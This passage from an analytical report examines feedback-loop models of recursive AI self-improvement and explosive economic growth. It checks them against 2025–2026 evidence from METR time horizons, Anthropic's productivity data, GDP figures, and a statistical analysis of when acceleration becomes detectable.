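| All four, with 10% of output due to a fixed input such as land | 9% | 14% |

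In the row for all four sectors, growth doubles at 8% automation and becomes explosive at 13%. Growth rises this steeply because each round of feedback sets off another. If every round is x times as large as the one before, the rounds add up to 1 / (1 − x) times the first, which is 2 when x is 0.5, 10 when x is 0.9, and infinite when x reaches 1. The growth rates are long-run rates, and the economy could take a long time to approach them.

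Without the economic loop, AI would not affect output, and output would not feed back into AI. The terms for production and other research would drop out, leaving f_S + 5 × f_H > 1, and the threshold would rise only from 13% to 17%. If chips also stopped improving, it would rise to about 100% of software research. Better chips therefore lower the threshold much more than the economic loop does. Even the 17% case assumes that companies keep buying better chips, since a new design cannot speed up hardware already in a data centre.

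The calibration also gives a realistic example of two feedback loops that can sustain acceleration only together. Suppose AI does all software research, with r at the chess value of 0.83, and 5% of chip research. Software then contributes 0.83 and chips contribute 5 × 0.05, or 0.25. Each is below the threshold of 1, but their sum, 1.08, is above it.

The later working paper includes a simulation over time and covers bottlenecks, both of which the January draft left out. Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the singularity arrives within six years. With the draft's parameters, this level of automation would make the left side of the condition about 1.33, with 1 from software, 0.25 from chips and only 0.08 from the rest of the economy.

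The condition has hardly changed since the 2025 presentation, and the August column still gives 8% and 13% as the main thresholds. The column differs from the draft only on the effect of automating a task in chip research. It puts this effect at about ten times that of automating a task in production, while the draft puts it at five times the effect in production and about ten times the effect in general research.

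Cunningham and colleagues apply the same framework to AI capability and divide the feedback into three parts. The first is the software loop. In the second, AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data. In the third, output pays for the compute used in research. Acceleration requires the three to add up to more than 1, so if the software loop contributed 0.6, the two economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.4. The second loop does not depend on better algorithms and could in principle sustain acceleration by itself. Calculating the economic loops requires five elasticities that the software loop does not. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration for simplicity and because the larger loops are slower.

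### Chips take years to build

The draft's equations leave out construction time. Invested output becomes working chips immediately, and better designs immediately raise the compute a dollar buys. If designing, manufacturing and installing a new generation of chips took two years, only three generations would fit into the six years of the simulation.

By Ord's theorem, a fixed delay of this kind would rule out a singularity in the hardware loop, though growth could still accelerate. The six-year date is therefore better read as a sign that fully automating software research could make growth very fast than as a forecast for chips or GDP.

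Davidson and colleagues interpret the condition as a threshold for a temporary period of super-exponential growth. They expect the assumptions behind it to fail eventually, for example when transistors cannot get any smaller.

### Paying for larger models

The cost of building a leading AI model has grown about tenfold every two years for six years, according to the January draft. If this continued, a single model would cost more than 1% of American GDP in 2028 and, if GDP barely grew, over 10% in 2030 and more than all of it in 2032. Davidson and colleagues think such growth is unlikely to continue unless AI raises output enough to help pay for it.

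A tenfold increase in model costs every two years is a rise of 216% a year, so GDP would have to more than triple every year to keep those costs at a constant share of it. Spending has grown this fast because companies have moved money into AI from other uses. Once AI reaches some maximum share of the economy, spending on it can grow no faster than output.

Compute would still grow faster than spending because chips get cheaper. If GDP grew by 3% a year and the price of computation halved every two and a half years, a constant share of GDP would buy about 36% more compute each year, far less than the recent 3.3-fold yearly growth in AI chips. Extrapolating that trend through the 2030s therefore assumes much of the economic growth that the models are supposed to explain.

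Revenue can postpone this slowdown for an individual company, but AI companies' combined revenue is limited by what the rest of the economy can spend. Cunningham and colleagues name electric power, capital and economic growth as possible limits on future compute.

### Elasticities measured before automation

The low threshold depends heavily on chip research, which supplies about two thirds of the total feedback when AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, because its r is 5. That value reflects decades of steady progress in chips. If r for chips fell to 1 as transistors approached their physical limits, the threshold for automation in all four sectors would rise from 13% to 28%.

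AI may also automate chip research less easily than software research. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI might become excellent at designing and testing chips while people still had to do the physical experiments, until robots were good enough to do them. The supply of human experimenters would then limit how fast chips could improve.

The other values are uncertain too. The software estimates come from fields such as chess and computer vision, because progress at leading AI laboratories has been too uneven to show a steady long-run return. The figure for general research already includes some of the contribution of software and chips, so the calibration may count it twice. All the estimates describe human researchers. AI might have higher returns, since copies of an AI system are equally good, while hiring more people can mean accepting less able ones. It might also have lower returns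 if so many researchers could not divide the work effectively.

The most important assumption is that σ is 1 within each sector, so tasks that only people can do never become a severe bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they consider such bottlenecks important. With σ below 1, the elasticities in the matrix shrink as AI labour grows, which is largely why growth accelerated so slowly in Jones and Tonetti's simulation of American private business. The working paper argues that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The outcome would then depend on how quickly the number of tasks AI can do rises, so passing 13% once would no longer be enough.

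Economists can test the assumption that σ is 1 by tracking labour's share of income. In the model, each task keeps a constant share of total costs, so automating 13% of the tasks in production would reduce labour's share from 60% to about 52%. If AI did that much of the work and labour's share barely changed, the tasks left to people would have become more valuable, as they do when there is a bottleneck, and the 13% threshold would be too low.

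## What measured progress shows so far

The data available by late 2026 allowed a rough check on whether AI research was accelerating as the models describe. AI progress had sped up, but there was only weak evidence that it could keep accelerating without more staff and chips.

### The software loop against its threshold

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the software loop was to the tipping point. They multiply three elasticities, and the loop passes that point if

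return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from software > 1

They set the first factor at 1 and the third at about 6.5. In Epoch AI's data, tripling a model's training compute adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling software quality does the same. The middle factor therefore has to be at least

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

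so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated an average. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey published in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, the gain is

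ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% a point. The product of the three factors is then 0.56, a little over half of what the tipping point requires. To reach 1, engineers would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive over the same 16 points.

The next table shows a new calculation that varies two of the inputs. METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026, and the workers' answers implied a 1.4- to 2-fold gain. Returns to research of 0.83 and 2.1 correspond to software that improves 2.5-fold and tenfold a year, respectively.

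| Productivity gain from AI | Product if the return to research is 0.83 | If it is 1 | If it is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Twofold | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop passes the tipping point only with the largest productivity gain and the fastest software progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to people's work. If staff account for a third of research costs, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

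The average could also understate the latest gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9% a point, but the latest gain would be 17%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the period since early 2025 than about the end of 2026. Chan and colleagues also write that AI's contribution is below the threshold but probably approaching it, but they cite this calculation, so their statement is not separate evidence.

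### Time horizons

The most widely quoted direct measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results.

METR introduced the measure in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), which found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026, or about tenfold growth a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

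The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time people needed for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the analysis. Plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This is expected because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that depends on task length could change it. For example, if METR gave the longest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would be harder than their recorded times suggest. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

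The benchmark trend may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If these gaps stayed constant and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the internal horizons would grow at the same rate as the benchmark-based ones but trail them by about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. A few months of internal data could understate progress, though, because staff choose which tasks to give AI and may hand over harder ones as it improves.

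In its November update, METR also tested models on work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, or to choosing a new research direction, because success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

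### A faster pace at Anthropic

In a report of 5 November 2026, METR also found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, an index of benchmark results, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's broader estimate, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.

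METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the report, so outsiders cannot check all the reasoning.

The finding is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is below its threshold. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive and made up a third of research costs, the resulting 1.6-fold rise in effort would fall within METR's interval, assuming progress is proportional to effort. The pace of progress could then double even if the feedback were too weak to sustain the acceleration by itself. Growing compute and staff could also explain part of the speed-up.

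METR's newer estimate still shows a large change by the standards of earlier forecasts. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. The newer estimate measures capability instead of effective compute, so it does not directly test those forecasts.

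### Lines of code and self-reports

Other figures from the laboratories suggest much larger gains. Anthropic reported that its engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Li and colleagues note that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

Counting code measures activity rather than progress. AI can write ten lines where a person would have written three, and easy code generation encourages people to write programs they would not have bothered with before. If experiments or human decisions limit research, extra code adds little. Counting agent workdays has the same problem, because a day spent on a failed approach counts as much as a day that produces an improvement. OpenAI pointed out that its figures also reflect an increase in compute, and that people still steer the work.

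People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who could use AI on only some of their 246 tasks. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence of their value today, but it shows that people can report a speedup when AI slowed them down. Even accurate survey answers may cover only the tasks for which people choose to use AI, which tend to be those where it helps most.

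Anthropic compared the next steps that Claude and human researchers chose at points in past research projects. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice about half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This is some of the best evidence that AI's research judgement is improving, but it doesn't show how much faster a project would go if Claude made all the decisions.

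Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development by August 2026 is closer to automation in the growth models, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own AI models. The effect on research speed also depends on how much the remaining 74% of the work limits overall progress.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale, since exponential growth accelerates on a linear scale but is steady on a logarithmic one. Ord points out that a finite-time singularity would still appear on both scales, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity at the same moment.

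Each tripling of compute adds about the same number of points to the Epoch index, so the index behaves like a logarithm. Steady progress on it corresponds to exponential growth in the measure of capability that Cunningham and colleagues use. If the pace doubles, as it did at Anthropic, capability switches from one exponential to a faster one. The switch could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a single step caused by something like more reinforcement learning, and one change of slope is not enough to tell which.

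Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes. If the share of working hours with a mistake falls from 10% to 1% and then 0.1%, that average rises from 10 hours to 100 and then 1,000. If the system then stops making mistakes, the average becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen from 99.9% to 100%.

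Ord argues that METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite horizon would mean that a system could reliably do tasks of any length that resemble those in the test. That system could still be worse than people at learning from few examples, learning on the job or having original ideas. Another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related problem with their distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. Suppose that AI gets better at improving algorithms, and that a 1% rise in software quality increases the yearly gain in software by 1.2%. Software progress accelerates. Broad capabilities, the ones most of the economy would pay for, also depend on how much each software improvement helps with them. If that effect shrinks by 0.3% for every 1% rise in software quality, the condition for broad acceleration becomes

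1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9

which is below 1. Each doubling of software quality would then make software progress about 15% faster but the progress of broad capabilities about 7% slower. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if traditional scaling, which means training larger models with more compute, were enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms while a lack of data held back other practical skills. A narrow system might also discover a better way to learn, in which case the gains would spread.

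The available data fit a narrow acceleration better than a broad one. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures of AI progress, all of which focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found none on a fourth measure, which tests models without external tools. That result is only weak evidence against a general acceleration, because Epoch AI had about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived. METR's results on judgement also suggest that the acceleration is narrow.

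### Economic output

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether growth across the whole economy is about to accelerate. In his model, growth can accelerate without limit if computers and software substitute easily for other inputs. Capital's share of income would then rise towards 100%, computers and software would make up more of the capital stock, and productivity would grow faster. Nordhaus looked for these and several other signs in American data and did not find most of them. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but even if those trends continued, a singularity would be many decades away.

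His data end before the release of ChatGPT, but the productivity test is easy to repeat with newer data. Output per hour in American business grew by almost 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, about 1.5% a year from 2004 to 2019, and about 2% a year from 2019 to 2025. The recent rate is higher than in the 2010s but lower than during the internet boom, so it shows no unusual acceleration.

A moderate effect of AI would be hard to see in these figures. In the 2026 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is less than half a percentage point a year, well within the normal variation. GDP also leaves out some of the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth much more to their users than AI companies earn from them.

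Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that output is a poor early signal. He thinks people could lose the ability to change how AI development turns out before output accelerates. An AI system might be very good at research, strategy or persuasion long before firms used it to produce many more goods. Christiano's definition of slow takeoff requires output to double over four years before it doubles over one, but in that case the four-year doubling would come too late to be a useful warning.

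Kokotajlo's argument is a good reason not to treat ordinary GDP growth as evidence that AI research is progressing slowly. It would be just as unsafe to infer from fast progress inside a laboratory that output will soon grow by 30% a year, because turning capability into output involves its own delays and bottlenecks. So far, output data provide no support for the forecasts of explosive economic growth.

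### How early an observer could tell

Even with a perfect measure, telling acceleration from steady growth takes time, because discoveries arrive irregularly. Li and colleagues calculated how much time in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They start from the fully automated software loop with Chan and colleagues' values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, but replace smooth progress with separate ideas. Each idea multiplies software quality by 1 + h, and the wait for the next one is random. Better software shortens the average wait by a constant factor

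q = 1 / (1 + h)^(λ−β)

If the first idea takes an average of w months, the time until software quality becomes infinite is

w × (e₀ + e₁ × q + e₂ × q² + …)

where each e is an independent random number with an average of 1. Randomness doesn't change whether the singularity happens, which still depends on r being above 1, but it turns the single date into a range of dates.

Li and colleagues then imagine an observer who sees every idea arrive and has to decide whether the rate is steady or increasing. The observer knows the initial rate and exactly how much each idea would speed up the next, and accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. Times in the table are in months from the start of the loop, except in the last column.

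| Gain from each idea | Average date of the singularity | 90% range | Ideas needed to decide | Average date of the decision | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

When progress comes from many small ideas, the random waits between them average out, so an observer can tell whether it is accelerating while most of the time is still left. A few large ideas delay that judgment until the process is almost over. If each idea doubles software quality, progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start by the time the observer can be confident that it is accelerating.

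For small ideas, the number needed is about

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each idea. An observer who did not know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues have not proved this figure.

Waiting also does not make the forecast more precise relative to the time left. If each idea doubles software quality, the average time left before the singularity is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion. To be 95% sure of finishing a twelve-month response before the singularity, a government would have to start while software quality still took at least 5.6 months to double. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doubling time is already down to 4.5 months when the loop begins, so the government would have to start before then.

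Uncertainty about r widens the range of dates much further. Li and colleagues chose a distribution for r that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's published intervals. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. The average wait is infinite, because the wait becomes extremely long when r is barely above 1.

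Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Their main model has no bottlenecks or training delays, and a fixed delay would remove the singularity. The detection times are also optimistic because nobody can observe ideas directly. For example, OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-written mathematics contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and the company withdrew three of them a day later. It is unclear whether each manuscript or each group should count as an idea. Outsiders who follow AI research mostly see a new model from each laboratory every few months, so their data resemble the lower rows of the table more than the first.
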